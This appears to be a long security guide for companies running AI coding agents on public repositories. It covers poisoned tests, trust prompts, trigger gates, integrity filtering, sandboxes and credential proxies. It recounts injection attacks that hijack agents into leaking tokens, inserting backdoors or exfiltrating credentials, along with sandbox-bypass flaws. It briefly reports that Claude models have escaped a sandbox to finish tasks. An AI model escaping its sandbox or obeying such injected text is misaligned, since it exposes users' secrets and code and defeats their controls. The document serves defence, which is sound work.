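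Users can partly protect themselves by cloning from the source where possible and reading the configuration file before opening a folder that arrived any other way, as Heaton (2026) recommends in *The repo someone sent you can run code before you read it*. Turning the performance setting off globally, a common tip that Heaton also recommends, doesn't work. Digital Matters points out that a repository's own settings override global ones, so an attacker's folder can turn the setting back on. As of 9 September, Heaton had found no reports of anyone exploiting these flaws.

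### What a user agrees to by trusting a folder

Even when a trust prompt appears on time, security still depends heavily on the user's answer. Adversa AI, a security firm, reported that a repository's settings could run code in Claude Code after a single click on the prompt. According to *TrustFall*, Anthropic declined the report because it considers that a user who trusts a folder consents to the whole project configuration. The command-line agents from Google, Cursor and GitHub behaved the same way. Adversa's variant for automated workflows needed no click.

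Anthropic's position is coherent, and most developer tools work on the same basis. But it assumes that users know what they are accepting, and Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) suggests that even careful users won't. Codex asks users to review each hook separately, and again if its definition changes. Datadog's researchers found a way around this review through the project's MCP settings, which can tell Codex to start a tool server on the developer's machine. In their test, Codex started the server without a second review. In Claude Code, project settings changed which copy of Git the harness ran, so the startup check ran a program from the repository instead.

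The hook review also covers only the definition, so if a hook runs a script, an attacker can change the script without changing the definition. The researchers conclude that an attacker needs only one hiding place that a reviewer misses. They advise developers to treat trusting a project like running its set-up script. Developers who wouldn't run that script on their own machine should open the project in a disposable environment without credentials.

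A user's decision to trust a folder also lasts longer than many expect. *Approve Once, Exploit Forever*, from the security firm Mindgard, objects that this trust extends to every later change by every contributor. Mindgard reported this to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in February 2026, and all three closed the report as not a bug. Codex's hook review now addresses part of the complaint.

According to SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* (2026), an attacker pushed a commit to five related repositories on 3 June 2026, describing it as a routine dependency update. The commit added no dependencies, but it did add a program and settings that would start the program through Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor, VS Code or the project's own test command. If Mindgard is right that trusting a folder also covers later changes to its settings, a developer who already trusted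 one of these folders would have received the new settings in an ordinary update without a new prompt.

Plugins, which extend an agent, come from outside the repository but belong in the inventory. Marketplaces protect users by pinning each plugin to one reviewed version. In September 2026, AIR Security found that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI requested the pinned version but never checked that the code they received matched it (Trent, 2026, *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*).

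### Running the tests

Tests fall between the two kinds of failure. The harness doesn't run them automatically, so the model can refuse to run them, but it rarely refuses because running tests is normal work.

*Beyond the Payload* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an attack's success depends on the task the agent is given. The researchers took 20 real open-source projects in four programming languages and planted code in each that tried to send a secret to an outside server. The attacker could alter any file in the project, as someone could through an accepted pull request or a stolen account, but didn't know what the user would ask for. The researchers varied the task, the style of the request and the extra rules given to the agent across 1,920 runs. An attack succeeded if a fake server inside the test environment received the secret. The main experiment used Codex with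 GPT-5.4.

| Task given to the agent | Successful attacks | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Run the test suite | 45.5% | 41.1–50.0% |
| Install and build the project | 24.9% | 21.2–28.9% |
| Add a requested feature | 14.8% | 11.9–18.2% |
| Fix a reported bug | 8.6% | 6.4–11.5% |

Zhu and colleagues describe the spread as up to 4.5-fold, although the highest and lowest rates in the table differ by a factor of about 5.3. They call test execution a silent attack surface because attacks often succeed and the agent seldom warns anyone. In a breakdown of two tasks, agents raised an alert in 8.2% of test runs and 30.9% of installations. The gap remained when the researchers counted only runs in which the agent had read the poisoned file. They attribute it to agents treating the build file as something to check during installation, but treating test files as tools to use when running tests.

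The kind of file may explain part of that difference, because the poisoned file was a build file in the installation task and a test file in the other three. Running tests and fixing bugs both used a test file, so the gap between 45.5% and 8.6% is better evidence that the task matters.

Nearly all the warnings came from runs in which the agent had opened the poisoned file. But test software loads files by itself, and in roughly one in six of the successful attacks during test runs, the agent had never opened the file. Using a better model would not solve this problem, because the model can't object to a file it hasn't read.

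Adding security rules to the agent's instructions produced more warnings but no significant drop in successful attacks, often because the warning came after the code had run. Very short, vague requests reduced successful attacks (odds ratio 0.71, 95% interval 0.51 to 0.98). In a matched example, the vaguer request led the agent to run two test commands instead of six, and it never reached the poisoned part of the suite. Doing less work is a weak defence, but the example suggests that the agent takes on more risk when it runs more of the test suite to check a fix.

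The pattern held for Codex with GPT-5.5, for the open-source agent OpenCode, and for Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, which resisted the attacks best. The agents could do anything without asking, so the rates don't apply to a setup with approval prompts or a sandbox. The newest model tested dates from April 2026. The ranking of the tasks is therefore more useful than the percentages.

### The company's inventory

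The table below assumes that the maintainer clones the public library, keeps the agent up to date and starts it on the main branch. The two most dangerous rows are the files in an outsider's pull request and the sample projects that customers attach to bug reports, because they let a stranger write something that the agent's machine will execute, which the text of an issue does not.

The company can reduce both without ignoring its customers. The agent can read a pull request as text through GitHub, without checking out the branch, and the maintainer should never start a session inside an outsider's branch or an unpacked attachment. If reproducing a bug requires running a customer's project, the agent should run it on a disposable machine.

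| Item | Who can write it | When the agent or harness reads it | Text or executed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue titles, bodies and comments | Anyone with a GitHub account | When the agent looks for bugs to fix | Text |
| Pull request titles, descriptions and comments | Anyone with a GitHub account | When the agent checks for an existing fix | Text |
| Files in an outsider's pull request | Anyone with a GitHub account | When the agent views the changes or checks out the branch | Text when viewed; executed if the agent runs the tests or starts in that branch |
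| Sample projects attached to issues | Anyone with a GitHub account | When the agent tries to reproduce a bug | Both, including any Git configuration inside |
| Branch names | Maintainers; outsiders in their own forks | When the agent lists or checks out branches | Text, but executed if software pastes the name into a command |
| Source files and comments on the main branch | Maintainers, and outsiders whose changes they merged | During the task | Text when opened; executed by tests |
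| README and other documentation | Maintainers, and outsiders whose changes they merged | Usually early in the task | Text, including set-up steps that the agent may carry out |
| Agent instruction files | Maintainers, and outsiders whose changes they merged | At the start of every session | Text, as standing guidance |
| Commit messages | Maintainers, and outsiders whose commits they kept | When the agent searches the history | Text |
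| Test files and build scripts | Maintainers, and outsiders whose changes they merged | When the agent builds or tests the library | Executed, often without the model reading them |
| Test output and error messages | Anyone who can influence the code, the test data or a package | After each command | Text |
| Packages and their documentation | Each package's maintainers, or someone who has taken over their account | On installation, during tests, and when the agent looks up usage | Both |
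| Project settings for hooks, tool servers and environment values | Maintainers, and outsiders whose changes they merged | At startup, after the trust prompt if the agent works correctly | Executed |
| Local Git configuration | The maintainer, and any program that runs on the machine; cloning brings in nobody else's | At startup, and whenever anything runs Git | Executed, for settings that name a program |
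| Plugins | Their publishers | At startup and during the task | Both |
| Web pages | Whoever controls the page, or can post on it | When the agent looks something up | Text |
| Private repository | Employees with push access | Whenever the agent's token or machine can reach it | Text; executed if the agent runs its code |

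## Deciding who may start the agent

Anyone with a GitHub account can write much of what the company's agent reads, but the company can still control who starts the agent by using a check called a trigger gate. A gate takes little work to set up because GitHub already records each person's role in a repository, and the main hosted agents have one on by default.

### The gates that vendors provide

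GitHub's hosted agent, Copilot cloud agent, works inside GitHub Actions and opens a pull request when it finishes. A user can start it by assigning it an issue. According to Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent*, only users with write access, meaning permission to push code, can trigger its work. On its bug bounty page, however, GitHub writes that anyone with permission to assign issues can assign the agent. These groups may differ, because GitHub's triage role lets a person assign issues but not push code. A company with triage collaborators should test whether one of their accounts can start the agent.

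Users can also set up automations, which start the agent without anyone assigning it. GitHub introduced them in June, with triggers such as a daily schedule or a new issue (*Schedule and automate tasks with Copilot cloud agent*, 2026), and in August it let a comment containing chosen text start one (GitHub, 2026). According to GitHub's *About Copilot automations*, they ignore events from people without write access unless somebody opts in, and they don't run in public repositories. Only an automation's creator can see it, not even the repository's administrators, and GitHub doesn't store it among the repository's files. A company therefore can't list its triggers by reading its repositories and has to ask its developers.

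GitHub's *Security Best Practices* explains that GitHub Agentic Workflows checks a person's role before the agent starts and cancels the run unless they have write access or higher. Pull requests from forks don't start a workflow unless its author allows them. The author can also open a workflow to everyone, which GitHub marks as high risk in public repositories. After the role check, according to GitHub's *Security Architecture*, software cleans the text of the issue or comment by converting HTML tags and removing control characters and links to unapproved sites. This defeats some tricks that depend on formatting, but a hostile request in plain English passes through unchanged.

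### What a gate prevents

If only trusted people can start the agent, an attacker can't choose its task or when it runs. The attacker has to leave text somewhere and wait for a trusted person to bring the agent to it. The restriction also limits spending, because GitHub bills each automation run to the automation's creator. If any new issue could trigger a run, a stranger could run up a bill by filing many of them.

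Some tasks give maintainers a reason to remove the access check. Anthropic publishes a ready-made component for running Claude Code in GitHub Actions, which by default refuses users without write access. RyotaK (2026) found in *Poisoning Claude Code* that Anthropic's example workflow for sorting new issues turned this check off for everyone. That made sense for the task, since strangers file most of the issues that need sorting. But it let any stranger try to hijack the agent, which could then leak its access token in a public run summary. Many projects had copied the example. Anthropic has since turned public summaries off by default, but RyotaK still advises against letting everyone start the agent, even in workflows with few permissions.

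Attackers look for this kind of misconfiguration. On 17 February 2026, somebody exploited a similar one in the workflows of Cline, another coding agent. According to Tenki, which sells an AI code reviewer, the attacker targeted Cline's pipeline for publishing packages, and an autonomous bot called HackerBot-Claw probed for similar mistakes in Microsoft and Datadog projects.

### Who called the agent and who wrote the text

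A gate checks who requested the run but does not check who wrote the text that the agent then reads. This gap is clearest when a maintainer assigns the agent a stranger's issue, because the maintainer has write access and the gate correctly lets the run start. Trail of Bits' *Prompt injection engineering for attackers* (2025) demonstrates an attack that used such an issue to make Copilot insert a backdoor into an open-source project. The *GitLost* leak also began with an assignment. In Orca Security's RoguePilot attack, Copilot automatically processed hidden instructions in an issue inside Codespaces, GitHub's online development environment, which led to a takeover of the repository. Microsoft had patched the flaw by the time The Hacker News (2026) reported it in February.

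Vendors fix the routes such attacks use to steal data, but GitHub doesn't treat the steering itself as a flaw. Its bounty page excludes reports that an issue influences what the agent does within its own repository. GitHub instead confines the agent to that repository, and Microsoft's *Agent execution limits and protections* confirms that Copilot cloud agent can't reach others. This boundary is sensible because nobody can reliably enforce one inside the prompt, but it leaves customers responsible for the issues they assign to the agent.

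Strangers can also start the agent through programs. Until January 2026, the check in Anthropic's action let through any GitHub App, which is a program with its own identity on GitHub. Anyone can register an app, and an app can open issues on public repositories where nobody has installed it, so strangers could start the agent through their own apps. The programmers presumably trusted apps because administrators choose which ones to install. RyotaK showed that an attacker could use this flaw to take over a repository. Anthropic's own repository for the action was vulnerable, and malicious code added there would have spread to every project that used the action. Anthropic fixed the flaw four days after the report. BoostSecurity's *Split-Second Side Doors* describes a related weakness in trusted bots that copy code from an outsider's fork into the main repository. The outsider can change the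 code just before the bot copies it.

### Changes after approval

Even if a maintainer reads an issue carefully before assigning it to an agent, the agent can read a different version. In *Copilot or Coconspirator*, the security researcher adnanthekhan describes how a stranger could file a harmless feature request, wait for a maintainer to assign it to Copilot, and rewrite it in the seconds before Copilot read it. The stranger could then restore the original and delete the altered version from the history, so a maintainer who checked later would find nothing wrong. In the demonstration, the rewritten request led Copilot to add a workflow that let the attacker collect the repository's secrets. GitHub fixed this race condition in July 2025.

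Anthropic's action had a similar gap. The token RyotaK extracted from the issue-sorting workflow could edit issues, including ones trusted users had written. In response, Anthropic changed the action to ignore anything edited after the trigger.

This fix depends on knowing when the trigger happened. Jha's *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run* reported in August 2026 that when a maintainer started the action by applying a label, the action reconstructed the time from the issue's event history. A collaborator with the triage role could add a later event that the action treated as the maintainer's. The action then treated a comment written after the approval as if it had been written before, and the agent read it. The gate had correctly blocked the same collaborator from starting a run.

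In Jha's tests, the maintainer asked the agent to copy an approval value from the discussion into a file. The agent copied the collaborator's value, committed the file and pushed it. In the matched runs where the cutoff hadn't moved, it pushed nothing. The comment contained only a value and no instructions, so a filter for hostile commands would have found none. Jha notes that an attack needs a suitable workflow, good timing and a task that uses the altered data. Anthropic rated the flaw high severity and had not confirmed a fixed version by 24 August.

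Saving the text when the maintainer approves it and giving the agent only that copy would remove this class of flaw. An agent that fetches the live issue has to work out which parts the maintainer could have seen, and Jha's report shows how easily that can go wrong.

### The phished employee

In the last kind of gap, the trusted user enters the attacker's words. In an internal Anthropic exercise in February 2026, a researcher sent an employee a phishing message that looked like ordinary collaboration and included a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt read like routine task instructions, but its setup steps included reading the employee's cloud credentials and sending them to an outside address. The employee ran it. Anthropic then tried the same prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the credentials out in 24 of them.

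That figure measures how one well-written prompt performed, so it is little guide to how often employees would fall for the message. It does show that the model offered almost no protection once someone had pasted the prompt. Anthropic explains that its model-level defences look for instructions that don't fit the user's request, and here the instructions were the user's request. A trigger gate has the same weakness, since an authorised employee did start the run. Anthropic adds that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same.

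Anthropic concludes that only limits on the agent's environment are reliable in this situation. If the agent can't open the credentials file, it can't steal the credentials, and if the network blocks the outgoing request, they stay on the machine. Both limits work regardless of what the user intended. A suspicious employee could have refused to paste the prompt, but a company can't count on that when the prompt looks like normal work.

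After the exercise, Anthropic's staff shared the working prompt on Slack to discuss it, and someone pointed out that some of the company's internal agents read Slack. The staff added a marker to the thread so that they would notice if an agent picked the prompt up.

### Filtering by author

A stronger control checks who wrote each item the agent reads, as well as who started the agent. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* describes a hypothetical internal coding agent that filters its data sources this way, with people reviewing anything the filter wrongly removes.

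GitHub's version is called integrity filtering, and it is part of Agentic Workflows. A gateway sits between the agent and GitHub. When the agent asks for a list of issues, the gateway works out a trust level for each one, removes those below a minimum that the workflow's author has set, and passes on the rest. The model never sees the removed items, so it can't follow them. GitHub defines the levels by the author's relationship to the repository and by whether anyone has merged the content:

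| Level | What qualifies | In the company's public library |
|---|---|---|
| Merged | Merged pull requests, and commits on the default branch, whoever wrote them | The library's accepted code and history |
| Approved | Content from owners, members and collaborators, and from trusted bots | Maintainers' issues and comments |
| Unapproved | Content from earlier contributors and first-time contributors | Outside programmers who have offered fixes |
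| None | Content from everyone else | Probably most customers' bug reports |
| Blocked | Content from accounts that the owner has listed, which the gateway always removes | Known spammers |

In public repositories, GitHub applies the approved level unless the workflow's author chooses another, but private repositories have no minimum by default. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* explains why its engineers didn't rely on scanning the text for attacks. Attackers can get past a scanner by rewording a payload or splitting it between fields, but neither makes them a maintainer. A stricter scanner also discards more legitimate content.

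An attacker can still steal a maintainer's account, and GitHub Next acknowledges that the filter would then let through whatever the attacker posted. The filter also lets through hostile text that a trusted person passes on, as Anthropic's staff did on Slack. It covers only what the agent fetches through GitHub's tools, so package documentation, web pages and test output need other controls.

The main drawback, as with lockdown mode, is that the agent doesn't see what outsiders write. GitHub's *Maintaining Repos with Agentic Workflows* therefore lowers the minimum from the default level to unapproved, so that the agent can see issues from contributors. That is a modest barrier, since a stranger can become a contributor with one accepted spelling correction. It may also exclude people the agent should hear from, because a customer who has reported bugs but never offered code probably still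 falls below it.

Alternatively, a person can vouch for individual items. A maintainer can raise an issue to "approved" by adding a label chosen by the workflow's author, or by reacting with a thumbs-up if that feature is on. This lets the agent use helpful reports from strangers, but someone has to read them first, and GitHub Next itself considers it impractical for maintainers to check everything an agent sees.

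GitHub requires a certain trust level from anyone who endorses an item with a reaction, but describes no such check on who applied a label. Triage collaborators can label issues, and so can workflows with permission to edit them. One of GitHub Next's sample approval labels is "triaged", which an automated sorting agent might well apply. A stranger who got that agent to label an issue would then have it endorsed without any person approving it.

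### Applying both controls to the company's agent

The maintainer currently starts the agent by hand on their own machine, so only the protections on the maintainer's login control who can start it. If the company moves the agent into a workflow, it should keep the default role check, leave pull requests from forks blocked, and ask its developers whether any of their automations accept events from outsiders.

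None of this helps much with the task as the maintainer worded it. To go through the open issues, the agent has to read text from everyone who has filed one, and passing the gate approves that reading in advance. The company should have the maintainer name particular issues and set the filter to "approved" so that the agent can't read the others. GitHub gives similar advice for any workflow that applies changes to code.

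For a short bug report, the safest way for the maintainer to vouch for it is to open a new issue and describe the bug in their own words. The person who reported the bug can't edit the new issue, and any text hidden in the original isn't copied. A report with a long error log is harder to restate, so approving it with a label is more practical. The label should have a name that no other automation uses, and only people who may push code should apply it. The maintainer should read the raw text, including parts that the browser doesn't display, and the agent should work from a copy saved when the maintainer reads it.

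Maintainers already read bug reports to decide which ones matter, so the extra work is bearable for a library that gets a few new issues a day. A project that gets hundreds a day would have to keep most of them from the agent, or have them read by an agent that cannot change anything.

The maintainer can still approve a malicious report that looks normal, or paste in a malicious prompt from a supposed colleague. Neither the gate nor the filter would detect either attack, and the maintainer's cloud credentials are still on the machine. Maintainers should treat a prompt they are sent with the same suspicion as a script from the same sender.

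## Choosing where the agent runs and what it can reach

If a maintainer approves a bug report that turns out to be hostile, the damage depends on what the agent can reach. On the maintainer's laptop, the agent can reach nearly everything the maintainer can. The company could instead use a hosted agent, which runs on a temporary machine in the cloud, or keep the agent on the laptop and restrict what it can reach.

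### The laptop and the hosted machine

A developer's machine usually holds SSH keys, cloud credentials, open browser sessions and copies of other projects. A hosted machine starts without these, but it still has whatever access the job needs. GitHub gives each workflow run a temporary token, the company may have stored other secrets for the workflow, and some agents can read every repository in the organisation. GitHub warns that a hijacked agent with shell access could search configuration files, workflow logs and Linux's records of running processes for credentials, then post them in encoded form in a public issue or comment.

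| | Developer's machine | Hosted machine |
|---|---|---|
| Assets in reach | SSH keys, cloud credentials, browser sessions, other projects | Job tokens, stored secrets, sometimes read access to the whole organisation |
| Persistence | A changed start-up file or a planted program stays until somebody finds it | The machine usually disappears, but pushed code and saved disk snapshots remain |
| Visibility to defenders | The company's monitoring software sees the agent's processes, which look like the developer's own | Defenders depend on logs from the vendor or the workflow |
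| Who bears the loss | The developer, the employer, and the owners of any other project on the machine | The company that owns the repositories and secrets, and the vendor if one customer's agent reaches another's data |

Malicious files can persist on hosted machines between sessions. Anthropic gives each cloud session of Claude Code a fresh virtual machine, but it saves a copy of the disk after the environment's setup script runs and starts later sessions from that copy for about a week. If the script installed a malicious package, those sessions would all start with it. According to Cursor's *Secrets & Network*, the company deletes a Cloud Agent's disk snapshot after 90 days without use, and each resumption restarts the count. A planted file could therefore remain indefinitely if someone resumed the agent every month.

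A vendor's isolation mainly protects the vendor and its other customers, which is how Anthropic describes its work on code execution in claude.ai. It does little to protect a customer who gives a hosted agent too much access to their own data. When organisations run cloud sessions on their own machines, Anthropic leaves isolation entirely to them.

### Operating-system sandboxes

The lightest boundary is a sandbox that the operating system enforces. The harness runs each command the model proposes as a restricted process. The kernel checks each attempt to open a file or a network connection, and any program that the command starts inherits the same limits. Claude Code and Codex both use Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux.

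In Claude Code's sandbox, a command can write only to the working folder and a temporary folder, according to Anthropic's documentation. It can't reach the internet directly and can connect only to a proxy, a relay program outside the sandbox that checks each requested hostname against a list of allowed domains, which starts empty. The sandbox also blocks writes to certain files inside the working folder, such as Claude Code's settings and Git's configuration, because a command that could edit them could arrange for code to run outside the sandbox later.

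Reading is much less restricted. By default, a sandboxed command can read almost the whole computer, including credential files, and Anthropic supplies no built-in list of files to protect. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, the prompt got the agent to read a credential file. The default sandbox would have allowed this, so the theft would have depended on whether someone approved the outgoing connection.

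Claude Code's sandbox can block access to files the user lists, but it covers only shell commands. The list doesn't apply to the file-reading tool, which follows separate permission rules, or to hooks and local MCP servers, which run with the user's full access. The sandbox is also off by default, and if it can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it unless the user has changed a setting.

The harness decides on exceptions to the sandbox. It runs outside the sandbox, so sandboxed code can't rewrite it, but it has the user's full authority, and the model makes the requests for exceptions. When a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may ask to run it again outside. The user decides in the ordinary mode, and a classifier decides in auto mode. If the user has turned permission checks off, nobody reviews the request. A rule allowing a particular command also approves running it unsandboxed.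 Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user's click could get something past this process. These requests can also arise without an attacker, because Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task.

Codex similarly asks the user before a command leaves the sandbox, and OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes rules that let chosen commands run outside it. Claude Code users can turn off retrying commands outside the sandbox, which is worthwhile for any agent that reads untrusted text.

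Anthropic found that the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%. That figure doesn't show how many attacks it stopped, but the sandbox probably improves security indirectly, since people read prompts more carefully when there are fewer of them.

### Containers

A container gives a group of processes their own view of files, other processes and the network, but they still share the host's kernel. A company can run the whole agent in one, including the file tools, hooks and MCP servers that a command sandbox leaves out. The agent can then reach only the host files that the person starting the container has mounted, or made visible inside it.

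Normally nobody grants exceptions while a container is running. The harness inside can approve a command, but it can't give the command more access than the container has. However, a process that gains administrator rights inside the container may be able to change any firewall rules kept there. A container that can access Docker's control socket, which is used to start and configure containers, effectively controls the host.

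What is inside the container matters as much as how well it is isolated. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* offers an example container with a firewall, but warns that if the user turns off Codex's own sandbox inside it, a malicious project can steal anything in the container, including Codex's credentials. OpenAI recommends that arrangement only for trusted repositories, so the company's library, which accepts test projects from customers, doesn't qualify.

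GitHub Agentic Workflows runs the agent in one container and the firewall, the gateway to GitHub and the model proxy in separate containers. The workflow's author fixes their rules in advance, so the agent can't request exceptions. GitHub's engineers designed these limits to hold even if an attacker runs arbitrary code in the agent's container. In the *GitLost* leak, the attacker didn't need to get past them, because the workflow had permission both to read the private repository and to post the comment.

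Anthropic uses gVisor for code that runs in claude.ai. gVisor handles a container's system calls itself instead of passing them straight to the host's kernel. Each session has its own temporary files and never touches the user's machine, so this setup is of little use to someone who wants an agent to work on local files.

### Virtual machines

A virtual machine has its own kernel, and software called a hypervisor keeps it apart from the host. Anthropic uses one for Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for general office work. The virtual machine can access only a folder that the user picks and Claude's own settings folder. Anthropic chose the stronger boundary because office workers can't be expected to judge a shell command, whereas most Claude Code users can.

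At first the whole Cowork agent ran inside a virtual machine. No outside process could let a command escape, so neither a hijacked model nor a careless user could obtain an exception. But if the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working. Anthropic then moved the agent loop to the host and left only code execution inside. It also moved local MCP servers to the host, partly because they were hard to audit inside the virtual machine.

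Anthropic says the first change had minimal impact on security, since the virtual machine still limits the code that the agent runs. That seems right for hostile commands. It is less reassuring for flaws in the harness, such as the bugs that ran code before the user had trusted a folder, because the harness now runs on the host, outside the virtual machine.

Strong isolation also makes an agent harder to monitor. Many companies run endpoint detection software, which monitors the processes on employees' computers for signs of an attack. Security teams evaluating Cowork found that their software couldn't monitor activity inside it, because the virtual machine appears on the host as a single opaque process. Administrators can retrieve event logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this isn't live monitoring. Codex can export similar records, though OpenAI leaves that off by default. GitHub's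 design is better for monitoring because the firewall, the gateway and the model proxy each log what passes through them.

### Published flaws and their status

In *Beyond permission prompts*, an early account of the Claude Code sandbox, Anthropic wrote that even a successful prompt injection would be "fully isolated". Its current documentation describes the sandbox as a way to reduce risk, not a complete boundary. The flaws published since the early account support the current description, and most are in the code around the operating system's sandboxing mechanism.

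The GitSpawn commands ran outside the sandbox, so the kernel did not enforce the sandbox's limits on them. At least one of the GitSpawn flaws was still unresolved in late September.

Anthropic's documentation also describes problems the company has since fixed. Before version 2.1.285 of Claude Code, a repository's settings could turn unsandboxed retries back on after the user had turned them off. Before version 2.1.284, the proxy connected to whatever address an allowed hostname pointed to, including a service on the developer's own machine or the internal address from which a cloud provider issues credentials to its servers.

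By default, once a user trusts a folder, the repository's settings can name commands that Claude Code runs outside the sandbox. Those commands still go through the normal permission rules, but a company that relies on the sandbox should enforce it through centrally managed settings with retries disabled, so that Claude Code ignores the repository's exceptions.

Readers can check all this only because Anthropic publishes it. Willison complains that sandbox makers rarely document their products well enough for him to judge how far to trust them, so a product with no published flaws may have had less scrutiny.

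### Credentials the agent never holds

A credential that never enters the sandbox can't be stolen from it, even if an attacker controls the agent. Keeping credentials out takes some care, because agents need them to do useful work and developers usually supply them as environment variables, which every program in the session can read.

OpenAI's *Sandbox security* warns that even a secret from a secure store is exposed once somebody injects it into the agent's environment. Hiding the secret from the model doesn't fully protect it either. Cursor replaces what it calls Runtime Secrets with a placeholder in command results, transcripts and commits, but still loads the real values as environment variables. The placeholder prevents accidental leaks, but a hostile program could read the variable and send it away without displaying it.

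If the agent has to hold a credential, the company can limit what a thief could do with it by using a token that covers one repository and expires with the session. Cowork's virtual machine gets a token with reduced access for each session, which Anthropic can revoke without logging the user out. Copilot cloud agent, which works in a single repository, gets no workflow secrets unless someone adds them to the agent's own environment, according to Microsoft's *Responsible use of GitHub Copilot coding agent on GitHub.com*.

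A proxy can keep the valuable credential out of the sandbox altogether. In a Claude Code cloud session, this works as follows:

1. The Git program inside the virtual machine sends its request with a stand-in credential of limited scope.
2. A proxy outside the virtual machine verifies the stand-in.
3. The proxy replaces it with the user's real GitHub token and forwards the request. If the request is a GitHub API call about a repository that isn't attached to the session, the proxy refuses it.

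Claude Code can do something similar on a developer's machine by giving commands a placeholder and substituting the real secret in requests to approved hosts. The user has to configure this for each secret, and the proxy has to decrypt the traffic. If a user masks part of a file with a search pattern that matches nothing, the real file stays readable by default on Linux.

These arrangements prevent theft but not misuse. A hijacked agent can't copy the GitHub token, but it can still push malicious code through the proxy, which attaches the token as usual. Anthropic's proxy rejects branch deletions but doesn't limit which branches a push can update, so the company has to set that limit on GitHub.

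Proxies are also newer and less tested than the systems around them. Anthropic reports that the hypervisors, gVisor and the Linux system-call filter all proved dependable, while its own allowlist proxy for Cowork let files out through an approved domain. It concludes that the weakest layer is usually the one a company builds itself. This is one company's experience, but the sandbox flaws above fit the same pattern. Every way of attaching credentials outside the sandbox needs a proxy, but Anthropic's experience is a reason to use a vendor's proxy rather than write one, and to give the real token narrow permissions in case the proxy fails.

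### What the products do by default

Most users never change the defaults, which differ a great deal.

| Agent | Isolation | Network | Credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex on the developer's machine | Operating-system sandbox, on | Off for commands | Local secrets stay readable unless the user blocks them |
| Codex cloud | Container | Off for the agent, open during setup | Available during setup, removed before the agent starts |
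| Claude Code on the developer's machine | Sandbox available but off | Open to any command that gets approval | Readable with the user's full access |
| Claude Code cloud | Fresh virtual machine | Allowlist that includes package registries, GitHub and large cloud providers | GitHub token held outside; environment variables readable |
| Copilot cloud agent | Temporary machine on GitHub Actions | Firewall with a recommended allowlist | Only secrets added to the agent's environment |
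| Cursor Cloud Agents | Virtual machine | Open, with every command run automatically | Secrets readable as environment variables, except those reserved for the build |

Codex has the strictest network default of these products, but its cloud version gives setup scripts full internet access, according to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*. The environment's secrets are also present during setup, so a malicious package installed then could steal them before the model reads anything.

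The firewall for GitHub's Copilot cloud agent doesn't cover MCP servers or the setup steps that a repository defines, and GitHub warns that sophisticated attacks may bypass it. Since April 2026, an organisation's administrators have been able to set one firewall policy for all their repositories (GitHub, *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent*, 2026). Otherwise, each repository sets its own.

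Cursor has the most exposed defaults of the hosted agents. Cursor warns that an attacker could trick an agent that runs commands automatically into uploading code to a malicious site. Customers can restrict which domains the agent can reach, and a company that lets the agent read public issues should do so before the first run.

### Working out the blast radius

To calculate an agent's blast radius, the company lists every file and credential the agent's processes can read or use, works out what each one gives access to, and includes any automatic actions taken on what the agent writes.

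The two most important choices for the company's agent are which machine it runs on and whether its GitHub token covers the whole organisation or only the public library. The assumptions in the table are that either token can read and push, that the laptop has no sandbox, and that the fresh virtual machine contains only the token and a copy of the library.

| What a hijacked agent could do | Laptop, organisation-wide token | Laptop, library-only token | Fresh virtual machine, organisation-wide token | Fresh virtual machine, library-only token |
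|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the private product's code | Yes | Yes, from a local copy or with the SSH keys | Yes | No |
| Change the private product | Yes | Yes, with the SSH keys | Yes | No |
| Use the company's cloud accounts | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Take browser sessions and other projects' files | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Leave something behind on the machine | Yes | Yes | No, if the company discards it | No, if the company discards it |
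| Change the public library | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If the agent stays on the laptop, narrowing its token doesn't change what it can reach, because the maintainer's other credentials are still there. Moving the agent to a fresh machine while keeping the organisation-wide token protects the maintainer's cloud accounts and personal files but leaves the private product exposed, so the company needs both changes.

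Even then, the remaining row is serious because customers install the library. A malicious change could also expose secrets that the agent never had. In adnanthekhan's demonstration, Copilot added a workflow through which an attacker could collect the repository's secrets. The calculation should therefore include any workflow that runs the agent's code, along with the secrets it uses. A backdoor that has already reached a release also remains there after the token expires.

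In the restricted setup, the agent can't reproduce bugs that appear only when the library runs inside the private product. A maintainer can investigate those bugs by hand, or rewrite the report in their own words and give it to a separate session that can read the private repository but can't access public issues or post publicly.

If the maintainers want to keep the agent on their laptops, they can run all of it in a container with only a copy of the library mounted and the library-only token inside. The answers in the last column then apply, as long as the agent can't escape the container and nobody mounts their home folder in it.

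## Closing the channels through which data can leave

A hijacked agent on a fresh machine with a library-only token finds almost nothing to steal. Many companies can't restrict their agents that far because the work needs private code, and even a company that does can lose the token. The next control is to stop data from getting out, which requires knowing every outbound channel. Vendors have repeatedly missed some.

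### The outbound channels

| Channel | How it carries data | What sends it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct requests | In the address or body of a web request | A command or script that the agent runs |
| Name lookups | In the name of the site that a program asks to find | The operating system, for a command |
| Package installs | Through the package's own set-up code, or in a package that the agent publishes | The package manager |
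| Images and links | In the address of the image or link | The browser or editor of whoever views the output |
| Web search and browser tools | In the search query or page address | The harness, or the vendor's servers |
| Comments, pull requests and pushes | In text or code that anyone can read | Git, or the agent's GitHub tools |
| The agent's own service provider | In files or messages sent to an attacker's account | Any program that can reach the provider |

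The last column matters because most controls cover only one kind of sender. Claude Code's sandbox limits where shell commands can connect, but its list of allowed domains doesn't apply to the tool that fetches web pages.

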